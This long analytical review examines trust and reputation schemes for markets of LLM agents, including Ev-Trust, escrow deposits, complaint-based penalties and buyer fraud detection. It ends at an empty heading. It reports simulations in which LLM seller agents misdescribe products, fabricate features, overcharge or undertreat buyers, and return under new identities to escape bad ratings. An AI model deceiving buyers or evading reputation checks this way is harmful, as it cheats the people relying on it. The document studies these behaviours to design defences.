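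Two thirds of the sellers in this market were dishonest, and new accounts were free. Kerr and Cohen show one example run for each test, though they report that other runs gave similar results. They didn't test EigenTrust or FIRE. Their results are good evidence that the five models they tested fail when new accounts are free, but weaker evidence of how much cheats would earn in a real market. Such (2013), in *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*, traces the weakness to the assumption that identities are long-lived, which doesn't hold in practice.

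### How Ev-Trust works

Wang and colleagues designed Ev-Trust for markets of LLM agents. In their design, a trust score changes what sellers can expect to earn, so that sellers who care only about money have a reason to be honest.

In each round, a buyer picks the seller it trusts most and offers a high price if its trust is above a threshold, or a low price otherwise. The seller can then do good work, do poor work cheaply, commit fraud, or refuse the job. It refuses if it doesn't trust the buyer, because buyers can also misbehave by giving good work a bad rating.

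In Ev-Trust, a buyer's trust in a seller starts at 0.5. After a deal, the buyer updates its direct trust based on the relevance and consistency of the seller's reply. To measure relevance, the buyer converts the request and the reply into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and computes how similar they are. Relevance drops to zero if the reply breaks an explicit requirement, such as a format or a numerical limit. To measure consistency, the buyer computes how far the reply lies from the average of the seller's past replies. Ev-Trust treats a sudden jump in this distance as a sign that the seller has changed its strategy, perhaps from good work to fraud.

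Bayes' rule combines the two signals, relevance and consistency. For example, a reply's level of relevance might be nine times as likely from a trustworthy seller as from an untrustworthy one, and its level of consistency 1.5 times as likely. Even odds then become 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 to 1, and trust rises from 0.5 to 0.93. If the reply is just as relevant but has a very unfamiliar form, and such a form is nine times as likely from an untrustworthy seller, the two signals cancel and trust stays at 0.5.

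The formula can push trust to 1 or 0 after a single reply. A reply identical to the seller's usual one has a distance of zero, which Ev-Trust treats as impossible for an untrustworthy seller. If the reply has any relevance, trust jumps to exactly 1, and later deals can hardly ever lower it. A single reply that breaks a format rule permanently sets trust to 0. Anyone who builds the system would have to cap both signals.

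The buyer asks neighbours it trusts about sellers it hasn't dealt with. To get its indirect trust in a seller, it multiplies its trust in each neighbour by that neighbour's trust in the seller, then averages the results. If it trusts two neighbours at 0.9 and 0.6, and they report 0.8 and 0.5 for the seller, indirect trust is (0.72 + 0.30)/2 = 0.51. Total trust is a weighted average of direct and indirect trust.

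A seller's expected income is its profit on the current job plus an estimate of its future business. This estimate grows with trust because buyers choose trusted sellers more often and pay them more.

### When honesty pays

Consider a seller that can charge the high price r whether it works or cheats. Good work costs it c. Fraud costs it d on average, counting any penalty. If it works honestly, buyers will choose it in future with probability p₁. If it cheats, they will choose it with the lower probability p₂. Ev-Trust values future business at α times the price times the probability of being chosen, where α is the weight that the seller puts on the future. Honest work is then worth more if

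(r − c) + α × r × p₁ > (r − d) + α × r × p₂

The present price appears on both sides and drops out, leaving

α > (c − d) / (r × (p₁ − p₂))

The numerator is what the seller saves by cheating today, and the denominator is the high price times trusted sellers' advantage in being chosen.

Suppose good work costs 3, fraud costs 1, the high price is 5, and buyers choose an honest seller with probability 0.9 and a cheat with probability 0.4. The honest seller's advantage is then 0.5, and the threshold is 2/(5 × 0.5) = 0.8. At that weight, honesty is worth 2 now and 3.6 later, while fraud is worth 4 now and 1.6 later, so both total 5.6. If noise in the trust scores shrinks the advantage to 0.1, the threshold rises to 4.

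These thresholds are probably too low because the formula counts future payments without subtracting the cost of earning them. If an honest seller expects a profit of 2 on each future job, using that profit instead of the price of 5 raises the threshold in the first case from 0.8 to 2.

The condition also compares good work only with fraud, and the same formula can give a very different threshold for poor work. Suppose poor work costs 2, which saves the seller 1, and buyers can barely tell it from good work, so honest sellers have an advantage of only 0.1. The threshold is then 1/(5 × 0.1) = 2. A seller with a weight of 1 would have a reason to do poor work, though not to commit fraud.

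Wang and colleagues use the condition to study a whole population. In their model, the share of honest sellers grows whenever honest sellers earn more than cheats, and the same goes for buyers. They prove that a market where everybody is honest is locally stable when the condition holds, which means that a few cheats who enter it will earn less than the others and die out.

Wang and colleagues also argue in an appendix that the market reaches full honesty from any starting point with at least some honest agents. This doesn't follow, because the argument assumes that honest sellers always earn more than cheats, and whether they do depends on how many buyers rate fairly. In a market full of false ratings, trust scores are a poor guide to who is honest. In their own numerical analysis, Wang and colleagues find a resting point where about 19% of sellers and 24% of buyers are honest. Honest sellers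 and cheats must earn the same there, which contradicts the assumption. The point is also a saddle, meaning that markets approach it from some directions and move away from it in others, so at least some markets with honest members never reach full honesty. The proof supports the claim that Ev-Trust can protect a mostly honest market, but doesn't show that it can make a mostly dishonest one honest.

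### The simulated market

Wang and colleagues tested Ev-Trust on 100 agents running GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, over 100 rounds. Buyers asked everyday practical questions and sellers answered them. A fifth of the agents were malicious at the start. In every round, new agents of random types joined, equal to 10% of the population, and agents inactive for more than five rounds dropped out. At round 60, malicious agents equal to 30% of the population joined at once. The researchers also ran the same market with adapted versions of EigenTrust, beta reputation and ICFP, a scheme that uses payments to reward truthful ratings.

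| Trust model | Good service, first and last round | Fraud, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Ev-Trust | 79% → 98% | 13% → 0% |
| EigenTrust | 78% → 85% | 7% → 5% |
| Beta reputation | 57% → 59% | 17% → 15% |
| ICFP | 82% → 69% | 14% → 21% |

Ev-Trust improved most, and good service under it stayed at 90% or more after the wave of malicious agents. Under EigenTrust, good service fell from 80% in round 50 to 75% in round 60, then recovered. Fraud under Ev-Trust was still 4% at round 90 and reached zero only in the final snapshot. It could easily have risen again, since new agents of random types arrived every round. Beta reputation started far behind the others, so its final figure is a poor basis for comparison.

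Ev-Trust did worse than EigenTrust at keeping out two of the three malicious types of seller. Lazy sellers, which give vague answers, took part in 14.2% of all deals under Ev-Trust, compared with 10.1% under EigenTrust. Sellers that behave at random took part in 10.5%, compared with 8.2%. Fraudsters had a smaller share under Ev-Trust, at 9.5% compared with 12.9%. Together, the three types had a slightly larger share of deals under Ev-Trust (34%) than under EigenTrust (31%). Lazy sellers also stayed in the market longer under Ev-Trust, for an average of 46 rounds compared with 31.

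The relevance measure probably explains much of this. The lazy sellers had instructions to stay on topic while leaving out anything useful, and a vague answer on the right topic can score well for relevance.

Ev-Trust succeeded most clearly against buyers that deliberately gave good sellers bad ratings. They took part in 3.1% of deals under Ev-Trust and 30.4% under EigenTrust. In Ev-Trust, sellers also rate buyers and can refuse those they distrust. This seems useful for any market in which ratings matter, however the scores are calculated.

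### Scripted cheats and missing identities

The fraud in this simulation was unusually easy to spot. Wang and colleagues told the fraudulent sellers to ignore the question and write absurd fiction, suggesting telepathic garden gnomes as a possible subject. In one logged exchange, a buyer asked about communication at work and received a recipe for spaghetti carbonara. A real fraudster would send a fluent answer to the question. In the pump example, checking the answer for relevance and consistency would not reveal that the human check was missing.

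Consistency is a poor sign of honesty. A seller that always sends the same vague advice is consistent. An honest seller's replies can become very different when the questions move from cooking to plumbing, or when it switches to a better model. The measure can catch a good seller that suddenly starts sending obvious nonsense, but it can't catch a seller that has cheated since its first sale, because there is no change to detect.

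The log also gives reason to doubt the claim that better incentives changed the sellers' behaviour. By Ev-Trust's own calculation, the seller of the carbonara recipe could expect $27.78 from good work and $17.58 from fraud. It committed fraud anyway because it had been instructed to. No trust score could have changed that, so buyers could only stop buying from it. Wang and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4 with the much weaker Llama 3 8B changed the task success rate by less than one percentage point. They interpret this as robustness, but one would also expect it if the scripts, more than the models, determined how agents behaved.

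*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that LLM agents competing for bids drifted towards deceptive strategies without being told to deceive, and gave justifications for them. Sellers like these would be a much harder test for Ev-Trust, because they would have a reason to keep their lies relevant and consistent.

The buyers also did not have to decide how much to rely on a score, because their instructions told them to choose the seller with the highest trust. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) treats the use of trust as a separate problem from forming it. It studies LLM agents that negotiate repeatedly while one of them secretly works against the rest, and it measures how much agreement an agent loses by failing to make the best use of the trust it has formed. Beta reputation is one of the methods its agents use to form that trust. Even in a market with excellent scores, fraud could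 still occur if buyers ignored the scores when a seller offered a low enough price.

The simulation has no Sybil identities. Each agent has one name, and no cheat deliberately returns under a new one. The trust formula depends on identity management, although Wang and colleagues say that their problem goes beyond it. False neighbours could vouch for a seller, as in the attacks that Cheng and Friedman analysed. In the logged deals, buyers accepted any seller with trust of at least 0.45, and newcomers started at 0.5. A cheat whose trust had dropped below 0.45 could therefore become eligible again by changing its name, much like the most profitable frauds in Kerr and Cohen's market.

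Wang and colleagues have since revised Ev-Trust to use the buyer's own understanding of the request when judging whether a reply is valid, and to allow for ordinary variation in a model's writing when measuring consistency. The second change should protect honest sellers whose replies vary, but it does nothing to stop cheats who reply consistently. The new simulations use factual questions from two public benchmarks and compare Ev-Trust with different rivals. Wang and colleagues report that malicious agents participated about 60% less than under those rivals and that fraud was about 50% lower, which is a more modest result than zero fraud. The agents still belong to seven fixed behavioural types, and factual questions with known answers are easier to check than most of what sellers would offer in a real market.

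### Separate scores for separate skills

All the models described so far give a seller a single score that covers every kind of work. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, looked at 14 LLM agents on AppWorld, a public set of tasks carried out in simulated phone apps. One agent was best at phone tasks, another at payments and a third at music. A buyer that sent every task to the agent with the best overall record would lose some of the benefit of using specialists.

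A buyer could instead keep a separate score for each skill, but most scores would then rest on very few deals. To fill the gaps, the buyer can also count evidence from related skills, giving it less weight. Xia and Wang found that this beats a single score only when agents differ a lot, records for each skill are sparse and the skills are related. On the real agents, the gain was small.

Borrowing also lets a cheat carry a reputation from an easy skill to a hard one. Suppose each menu translation counts a tenth as much as a pump manual when a buyer judges a seller's ability with manuals. An honest specialist has done 20 manuals, 18 of them well, and scores 0.9. A cheat has done 200 menus, all well, and no manuals. These count as 20 successes out of 20, so the cheat scores 1.0 and wins the job. Giving menus less weight doesn't help, because it shrinks the successes and the total alike, and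 even one successful menu would give the cheat a score of 1.0.

In Xia and Wang's simulated attack, a cheat of this kind raised the buyer's loss from 0 to 0.94 without anyone lying about its record. On this scale, 1 means choosing a useless agent over a perfect one. Their test of whether separate scores are worthwhile also failed under attack, giving a loss of 0.06 when the honest value was a gain of 0.19. Learning from past data which skills go together made things worse, because the attack exploits real connections between skills.

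A rule against borrowing for any seller with no record in the skill itself did limit the damage. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* is stricter and never lets trust cross from one field to another, so an agent with an excellent record in coding starts at 0.5 in medicine. Honest agents then have to prove themselves again in every field. The milder rule spares them that, but a cheat can satisfy it with a single job, even a failed one. If the menu translator took on one pump manual and botched it, the buyer could start borrowing again and would count 20 successes out of 21, a score of 0.95, which is still above the specialist's 0.9.

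## Simulated markets in which sellers can lie

The fraudulent sellers in the Ev-Trust simulation followed a script, so their behaviour could not show whether a market's rules give sellers a reason to be honest. In three experiments from 2026, LLM sellers choose whether to cheat. They can earn more by misdescribing or skimping on what they sell, and the researchers vary what happens to those who do. Sellers cheated in all three experiments. Some conditions greatly reduced the cheating, but this seems to have been due more to the text in the sellers' prompts than to the money they lost.

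### A deposit behind each claim

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online marketplace called TruthMarketTwin, where ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. In each round, a seller decides whether to make high-quality or low-quality products and how to advertise them. The platform sets the price according to the advertised quality. Buyers learn the true quality only after paying, and then give the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that later buyers can see.

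A high-quality product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to a buyer. A low-quality one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. Buyers and sellers both gain from an honest sale at either quality, but a seller earns the most by selling a low-quality product as a high-quality one.

In some runs, sellers could also back a claim with a deposit held in escrow. Lei and colleagues call such a claim a truth warrant. The deposit on a high-quality claim was $8. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge it and would receive the deposit if the claim was false.

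| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality honestly | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high | $6 | −$4 |
| Does the same with a deposit, and the buyer challenges | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a share p of the lies that carry a deposit, such a lie earns the seller 6 − 8p dollars on average. This is less than the $4 from an honest sale once p is more than a quarter. Buyers have good reason to challenge, because they have seen the product by then and win $8 for a $1 fee.

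The threshold of a quarter applies to a single product. A seller has $18 to spend on production in each round, which pays for nine low-quality products, or for four high-quality products and one low-quality one. Lying about all nine low-quality products earns $54, while selling the mix honestly earns $17. Over a whole round, lying is therefore more profitable until buyers challenge slightly more than half of the lies, assuming that the deposits don't come out of the $18.

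Because the deposit is voluntary, a seller's decision to post one is, in theory, informative. An honest seller gets the deposit back, so buyers can assume that a high-quality claim without one is false. Lei and colleagues show that if buyers reason this way, honest sales of high-quality products are an equilibrium. With ratings alone, careful buyers would refuse all high-quality claims and only low-quality products would sell, as in Akerlof's market for used cars.

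### Fewer counterfeits, but no lost deposits

Lei and colleagues ran the market five times with ratings alone and five times with ratings and deposits. The table shows averages per run. Counterfeits are low-quality products that sellers passed off as high-quality.

| | Ratings alone | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality products sold honestly | 216 | 364.6 |
| Low-quality products sold honestly | 95.2 | 83 |
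| Counterfeits sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Counterfeits fell from about 13% of sales to 3%. This share varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 21.5 under ratings alone, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

The 32 or so counterfeits that buyers avoided, at $4 each, account for only about $127 of their extra $709. Nearly all the rest came from additional high-quality products, because sellers spent about 92% of their production budgets in the market with deposits and only 64% in the other. Buyers had so much money that they bought every product on offer in both markets, so the difference must come from what sellers chose to make. Lei and colleagues' suggestion that buyers responded to the deposits as a sign of credibility does not explain it.

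This also means that bad ratings do not reduce a seller's profit. As Lei and colleagues point out, a seller that cared only about profit should have lied about every product in the market with ratings alone. It should have done the same in the market with deposits and not offered one, because buyers also bought products without deposits. Most sellers were honest in both markets even though honesty earned them less.

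No seller seems to have lost a deposit. The 14 counterfeits in the market with deposits would earn $84 at $6 each, which is exactly the dishonest profit that Lei and colleagues report. The buyers' total also includes no winnings from challenges. The sellers that still lied had either offered no deposit or met buyers that didn't challenge them.

Actual losses therefore can't explain why lying fell. Sellers in the market with deposits were probably reacting to their instructions, which, unlike those in the other market, described the penalty with worked examples. The threat might stop working once sellers noticed that they could lie without a deposit and still find buyers, but they had little time to notice this in ten rounds.

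An earlier study, *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025), tested staked claims with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. According to Lei and colleagues' summary, LLM sellers deceived human buyers when ratings were the only restraint, while deposits reduced the deception and raised honest sellers' profits. The agreement between the two studies is encouraging, but they aren't independent, because Mehta worked on both and TruthMarketTwin uses the earlier study's deposit scheme.

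### What sellers planned and what they did

In separate runs with ratings alone, Lei and colleagues asked every seller in every round whether it would exploit five weaknesses of ratings, which they took from Kerr and Cohen's work on planned fraud. Each question had two possible answers.

| Weakness | Sellers that chose to exploit it |
|---|---|
| Leaving the market before any punishment | 100% |
| Returning under a new name | 63% |
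| Having no record at the start | 43% |
| Building up a reputation cheaply to use later | 23% |
| Delay before ratings appear | 16% |

These rates depend heavily on the wording. For the question about leaving, sellers had to imagine the final round and could "switch to Low Quality to maximize profit". All of them accepted, which isn't surprising because they had already read that profit was their sole objective. The question about delayed ratings described the same kind of choice as a plan to "act dishonestly", and only 16% accepted. In the question about new names, each seller read that it had many bad reviews because of its past fraud, whether or not this was true. Another question was about cutting prices, which no seller in this market could do.

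The questions may also have given sellers the idea of listing counterfeits. In the runs with questions, sellers listed an average of 131.6 counterfeits, nearly three times the 45.8 in the main comparison, even though the trust rules were the same. Lei and colleagues kept the questions out of the sellers' memory, which should have prevented this effect, so the difference may have another cause.

The sellers' actions are better evidence than their stated plans. They reset their identities 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller, to escape bad ratings, as theory predicts. Their plans for the final round are harder to confirm. If all ten sellers had switched to low quality at the end, almost no high-quality products would have remained. But in the main comparison, every round from the second on had at least 13 high-quality products and between 10 and 13 low-quality ones. The sellers' written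 reasoning did turn to deception more often in the last three rounds.

Some human sellers also behave worse shortly before they leave a market. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) tracked eBay sellers and found that they received more negative feedback just before leaving than over their careers as a whole. Lei and colleagues put the increase at 44%. Some of these sellers may have cheated because they were about to leave, while others may have left because their business was already failing. Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave. In an earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu suggest that some of them may come back under a new identity, as the simulated sellers did.

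Ratings affected sales on eBay but not in TruthMarketTwin. After an eBay seller's first negative rating, its weekly sales growth fell from 5% to -8%. Later negative ratings arrived faster and had much less effect. TruthMarketTwin therefore probably understates the effect ratings can have when buyers have other sellers to choose from.

### The price war and the sellers' channel

Lei and colleagues also tested whether financial pressure makes sellers lie more. They let sellers talk to one another in a shared channel and began each run by posting one of three messages there. The first announced higher platform fees, the second warned that competitors had cut their prices by 18% to 25%, and the third demanded a loan payment of $8,400 from a seller with $2,100 in its account. The table shows the average number of counterfeits per run.

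| Message | Ratings alone | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Deposits hardly reduced lying when sellers were told there was a price war. The platform still fixed every price, so this message didn't change any seller's margin. Lei and colleagues nevertheless conclude that deposits are weakest when competition squeezes profit margins, because honest sellers then have less to gain. The averages of 9.8 and 8.0 also come from five runs each, with standard deviations of about 7, so the true effect of deposits here could be much larger or zero. If the price-war message did matter, a false statement about the market can change how LLM sellers behave even when their payoffs stay the same.

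The results for ratings alone are harder to explain. In the main comparison, where sellers had no channel for talking to each other, there were 45.8 counterfeits per run under ratings alone. With a channel and a message about money trouble, there were fewer than 10. On these figures, letting worried sellers talk to each other reduced lying more than deposits did in the main comparison. No condition had a channel without a message, so the effects of the two can't be separated. One appendix describes the main runs as having a channel too, in which case the messages alone would have to explain the difference.

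So the size of the benefit from deposits is very uncertain. If sellers in a real market lied as rarely as the sellers with a channel did, deposits would prevent much less lying than the headline result suggests.

### When a lie is hard to prove

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and LLM agents in late 2026 can run on much more capable models. A newer model might infer that bad ratings carry no penalty and that it can lie without posting a deposit. It might also have had better training in honesty, and only new runs could show which of these effects matters more.

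The other main limitation is that lies are easy to prove in this market, and a newer model wouldn't change that. Every buyer discovers the true quality for free, a challenge costs $1, and the verdict is always right.

Suppose buyers could prove only one lie in five. A lie backed by an $8 deposit would then earn 6 − 8 × 0.2 = $4.40, again more than honesty earns. In general, the deposit has to be larger than the seller's saving from poor quality, $2 here, divided by the chance that a lie is proved. The deposit would have to exceed $10 if buyers could prove one lie in five, and $40 if they could prove one in twenty. In the second case, a seller would have to tie up more than five times the price of the product and could lose it all through one mistaken verdict.

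For the pump maker in the earlier example, a deposit would work well for the promise that the manual will be in Vietnamese, but badly for the promise that a human will check it. Evidence of a skipped check might not appear until a bolt is stripped several months later, and even that wouldn't prove that no human had read the page. The market would have to hold the deposit until then and pay someone to judge the dispute. This might be worthwhile for a $28 translation if errors would be expensive, but not for a payment of 26 cents.

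### Penalties based on complaints

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty based only on complaints, for platforms that can't check sellers' claims. They tested it in simulated markets of 30 LLM sellers with product data from real brands. Each seller saw some of its product's true features and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. Fabrication meant adding a feature the product did not have, such as "waterproof" for a bag that leaks.

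Asking sellers to be honest had a limited effect. Yang and colleagues tested six wordings of the request, including a strict rule and an ethical appeal, on four models. When other instructions pressed sellers to beat their rivals, between 43% and 93% of the features they added were false. One of these instructions told sellers that their only objective was to be more attractive than their competitors, and another told them to "ignore generic disclaimers". The test therefore measures which of two conflicting instructions a model follows as much as whether it will be honest when asked.

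The penalty has to deal with mistaken complaints. If a platform lowers a seller's reputation in proportion to its complaints, honest sellers also lose, because some satisfied customers complain in error. Yang and colleagues' penalty, called CARP, ignores complaints up to a certain level:

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × (complaint rate − τ), or zero if the complaint rate is below τ

Here c sets the overall severity, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, τ is the complaint rate the platform tolerates, and λ makes the penalty heavier for well-rated sellers. In the experiments, τ was about 7.5% and λ about 3.6. An honest seller with a 5% rate of mistaken complaints loses nothing. A seller with a 17.5% complaint rate is ten percentage points above the limit, so it loses 0.1c if its reputation is 0 and 0.46c if its reputation is 1.

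Well-rated sellers face a heavier penalty because their customers examine claims less closely and so complain less when misled. A λ of 3.6 means a misled customer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the lowest reputation as about one with the highest. Yang and colleagues assumed this ratio and didn't measure it. To find τ, the platform treats the complaint rate of the least complained-about sellers as the normal rate of mistakes. This works only if enough sellers are nearly honest.

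The tolerance helped honest sellers, who kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty and 96% under beta reputation. Without the tolerance, they would have lost 11% of their sales under CARP. Buyers were also better off under CARP than under the other penalties for all four models.

But the penalty alone hardly changed how much sellers lied. Lying fell only when sellers also received a note after their reputation dropped. The note told them that the last change to their listing was hurting them and that they should "reverse that specific change". A second version kept reminding them of this after their reputation had recovered. With the penalty and this second note, fabrication fell by 57 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B and 62 for Llama 3.3 70B, the two models that lied most. It fell by 17 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A neutral note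 about the wording and layout of listings had almost no effect, with or without the penalty.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, since sellers stopped lying when it reduced their sales. A simpler explanation is that the sellers followed the note. This fits better with the finding that when the note appeared in every round, sellers became honest even in a market with no penalty for lying. After a drop, 62% to 80% of the sellers' explanations correctly linked the loss to a claim they had added, but a seller that had just read the note could easily have taken this explanation from it.

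An open market would have trouble using the note, because the operator controls the seller's prompt and a dishonest operator would leave the note out. The platform could send the same words as an ordinary message, but the seller could ignore it. CARP would still protect some buyers, because the platform controls its ratings and a seller with a low reputation sells less. It's hard to say how many, since Yang and colleagues compared the penalties only on sellers that had the note.

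They also tested whether sellers could exploit the tolerance. They told LLM sellers that the platform forgave a small number of complaints and told them to stay just below the limit. The sellers misjudged this, fabricated between 47% and 77% of the features they added, and lost their reputation, but they still misled between 24% and 35% of buyers. A seller that calculated perfectly could avoid the penalty but would mislead only about 2% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common.

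CARP relies on buyers' complaints, so it can catch a false claim only if buyers can tell that it is false. In the simulation, complaints rise automatically with the share of false claims, which is reasonable for a bag that leaks in the rain. But a buyer of the pump manual has no reason to complain about a missing human check, so a seller could falsely promise one every time and stay below the tolerance. The simulation also leaves out false complaints from rivals and penalised sellers who return under new names.

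### Services that buyers can't judge

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied a market much closer to the pump example. The sellers are experts, like mechanics or doctors, who know what a customer needs when the customer doesn't. Each market has four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1. A buyer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one. The expensive treatment costs the seller $6 and solves either problem, while the cheap one costs $2 and solves only the small problem. A solved problem is worth $10 to the buyer. A buyer who stays out of the market keeps $1.60.

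A seller can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the expensive one for a small problem, or charging for the expensive one after giving the cheap one. With no rules, a selfish seller always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. A buyer who expects this has a 50% chance of a solution. That chance is worth $5, and the buyer will pay at most $3.40 for it. In theory, the market survives with poor service at a price of $3.

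In 50 single-round markets, GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated goal charged about $8 for the expensive treatment and always planned to cheat, and no buyer dealt with them. When Erlei and Meub made the sellers liable, so that they had to solve every problem, all buyers took part. Sellers still overcharged, which moved money from buyers to sellers but left no problem unsolved.

Buyers responded to prices but not to the incentives those prices gave sellers. In one set of markets, buyers could see which treatment they had received, so a seller could charge only for that treatment. Sellers with no stated goal charged an average of $4 for the cheap treatment and $7 for the expensive one, for a profit of $2 on the cheap treatment and $1 on the expensive one. They therefore had a reason to give everyone the cheap treatment, but every buyer accepted. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff charged $5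 and $9, a profit of $3 either way, so they had no reason to cheat, yet no buyer accepted. Buyers turned out to be right to refuse, because many of these sellers planned to cheat anyway.

Erlei and Meub then ran 15 markets per condition for 16 rounds each. Prices fell and most buyers entered the market, but sellers hardly became more honest. The table shows how often sellers gave, or planned to give, the cheap treatment for a big problem. The human figures come from a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter with nearly the same rules.

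| Rules of the market | Humans | No stated goal | Told to maximise own payoff | Told to care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 99.8% | 100% | 2% |
| Buyers recognise sellers | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Buyers see the treatment | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0.2% |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% |

Human sellers cheated less under both rules. The LLM sellers barely responded, except that those with no stated goal cheated somewhat less when buyers could recognise them but couldn't see the treatment. Each buyer knew only its own history with a seller, so public ratings might have worked better, but the buyers made little use of the history they had. In the market with no other rules, buyers facing selfish sellers earned a total of $160 when they couldn't recognise the sellers and $55 when they could. They would have earned $102 by staying out. When sellers had no stated goal,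 recognition raised buyers' earnings from $103 to $184.

LLM buyers also tended to choose the same seller. Sellers with any customers had about three of the four buyers on average, compared with 1.5 in the human markets. A single cheating seller can therefore reach most of the market quickly.

The seller's stated goal mattered far more than the rules. Sellers told to care only about fairness almost never undertreated buyers, but they gave many an unnecessarily expensive treatment. Honesty instructions failed in Yang and colleagues' markets, but sellers there were also told to win sales at any cost, while these sellers had only one goal.

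A buyer can't see which goal an operator has given its agent. Erlei and Meub cite an earlier experiment by Erlei in which human experts delegated their decisions to LLM agents with openly stated goals. The more generous experts won customers from the selfish ones. In an open market, a buyer would also need proof that the seller was running on the instructions it had published.

Operators also need a reason to choose a fair goal. With no rules, fair sellers earned less than selfish ones, and just about broke even when buyers couldn't recognise them. When buyers could see the treatment, fair sellers earned $0.85 a round, compared with $0.54 for sellers told to maximise their own payoff. However, all four sellers in each market had the same goal. A fair seller competing with three selfish ones might do worse, especially if buyers choose the lowest price.

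## Simulated markets that test whether buyers detect fraud

The operator of a buyer agent can choose its model and tell it what to look out for, but can't choose the seller's instructions. Several simulations test how well buyer agents cope with dishonest sellers. In the most direct test, buyers avoided most of the fraudulent listings, but they also made fewer bids as fraud spread. In other tests, buyers were poor at comparing offers, and some accepted the first one almost every time.

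### One cheat behind nine sellers

Agent Bazaar, by Karten and colleagues, simulates a used-car market in which twelve sellers offer cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. A single cheat controls zero, three, six or nine of the sellers, depending on the run. It sells only poor cars but advertises them as better. In each round, a buyer sees up to five random listings, each with a price, a description and the seller's rating, and can bid on one or pass. It also sees its own last ten purchases, without the sellers' names. After buying, it learns the car's true quality and can vote the seller up or down. A seller's rating is the share of positive votes among its last ten. The cheat replaces badly rated identities with new ones, which start with a rating of 0.8.

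A mint car is worth $50,000 to a buyer and sells for at least $42,500, while a poor car is worth $5,000. A buyer that pays $42,500 for a "mint" car gains $7,500 if the listing is true and loses $37,500 if it is false, so it should bid only if it is at least five-sixths sure that the listing is true. With three false identities among the twelve sellers, a buyer that couldn't tell them from the honest sellers would be only three-quarters sure, and should not bid.

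The buyers could tell the cheat's sellers from the others fairly well. Karten and colleagues ran each version of the market three times with each of three buyer models. When the cheat controlled three of the twelve sellers, it took less than 5% of the revenue. When it controlled nine, it took between 10% and 17%. Buyers using Gemini 3 Flash were the hardest to cheat, perhaps because all the sellers used it too, so these buyers were judging text from their own model.

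### Honest sales that never happened

As the cheat went from three identities to nine, bids fell from about ten a round to six. The cheat's share of revenue doesn't show this loss. If buyers refused every car, neither the cheat nor the honest sellers would earn anything. Lost honest trade also makes a market for lemons collapse in Akerlof's theory.

Part of the fall comes from the design of the simulation. The false identities replaced honest sellers, so only three honest sellers remained when the cheat had nine identities. If each seller lists one car, a buyer that sees five listings has a 16% chance of seeing no honest car. On average, about two of the twelve buyers would see no car worth buying, even if they could spot every lie. That could explain about half of the missing bids. The rest are probably from buyers that saw an honest car but did not bid on it. False listings would also crowd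 out honest ones in a real market if buyers looked at only a few listings.

Ratings could have prevented much of the damage. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while false identities started at only 0.8 and fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues found that buyers did not use this difference systematically. They also ran the market with ratings hidden but report results only for visible ratings, so it is unclear how much the ratings helped.

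After the first few rounds, a buyer could have avoided nearly all the fraud by refusing any seller rated below 0.9. This would work in the simulation because no honest seller arrives late. In an open market, an honest newcomer would also start at 0.8, and if every buyer followed the rule, the newcomer would never make the first sale that could raise its rating.

### Sceptical instructions and training

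Karten and colleagues gave buyers more sceptical instructions, which warned that some sellers misrepresent their cars, listed the usual price range for each level of quality, and told buyers to weigh the description against the seller's rating and their own past purchases. Buyers also reviewed their earlier decisions. When the cheat used six false identities and the buyers were Gemini models, the cheat's share of revenue fell by about 30%, while the number of bids stayed about the same.

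The buyers' total result improved from a heavy loss to roughly break-even, which a buyer could also have achieved by never buying anything. Still, sceptical instructions are easier to adopt than the notes that made sellers more honest in Yang and colleagues' markets, because a buyer's operator gains from making its own agent more careful.

The other remedy was to train Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model with nine billion parameters. Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions over many attempts. One trained buyer traded alongside eleven untrained ones. Its reward was based 40% on detecting false sellers, 30% on its own gains and 30% on the health of the market.

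Detection rose from 88% to 92%, while the number of false identities increased from three to about seven. The improvement is small compared with the variation during training, when detection ranged from 87% to 95%. The trained buyer's purchase rate was 11% for false listings and between 17% and 33% for honest ones.

Karten and colleagues don't define the honest rate precisely, so it's hard to say how cautious this is. If both rates are shares of the listings the buyer saw, and half of those listings were false, the buyer would see 2.5 honest cars in an average round. It could buy only one, so its honest rate could not exceed 40%. A rate of 17% would then mean many missed purchases, but 33% would be close to the limit. Under the same assumptions, between a quarter and two fifths of the cars it bought would have been fraudulent, so even a detection rate of 92% doesn't rule out a lot of fraud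 among purchases.

### Model size and the combined score

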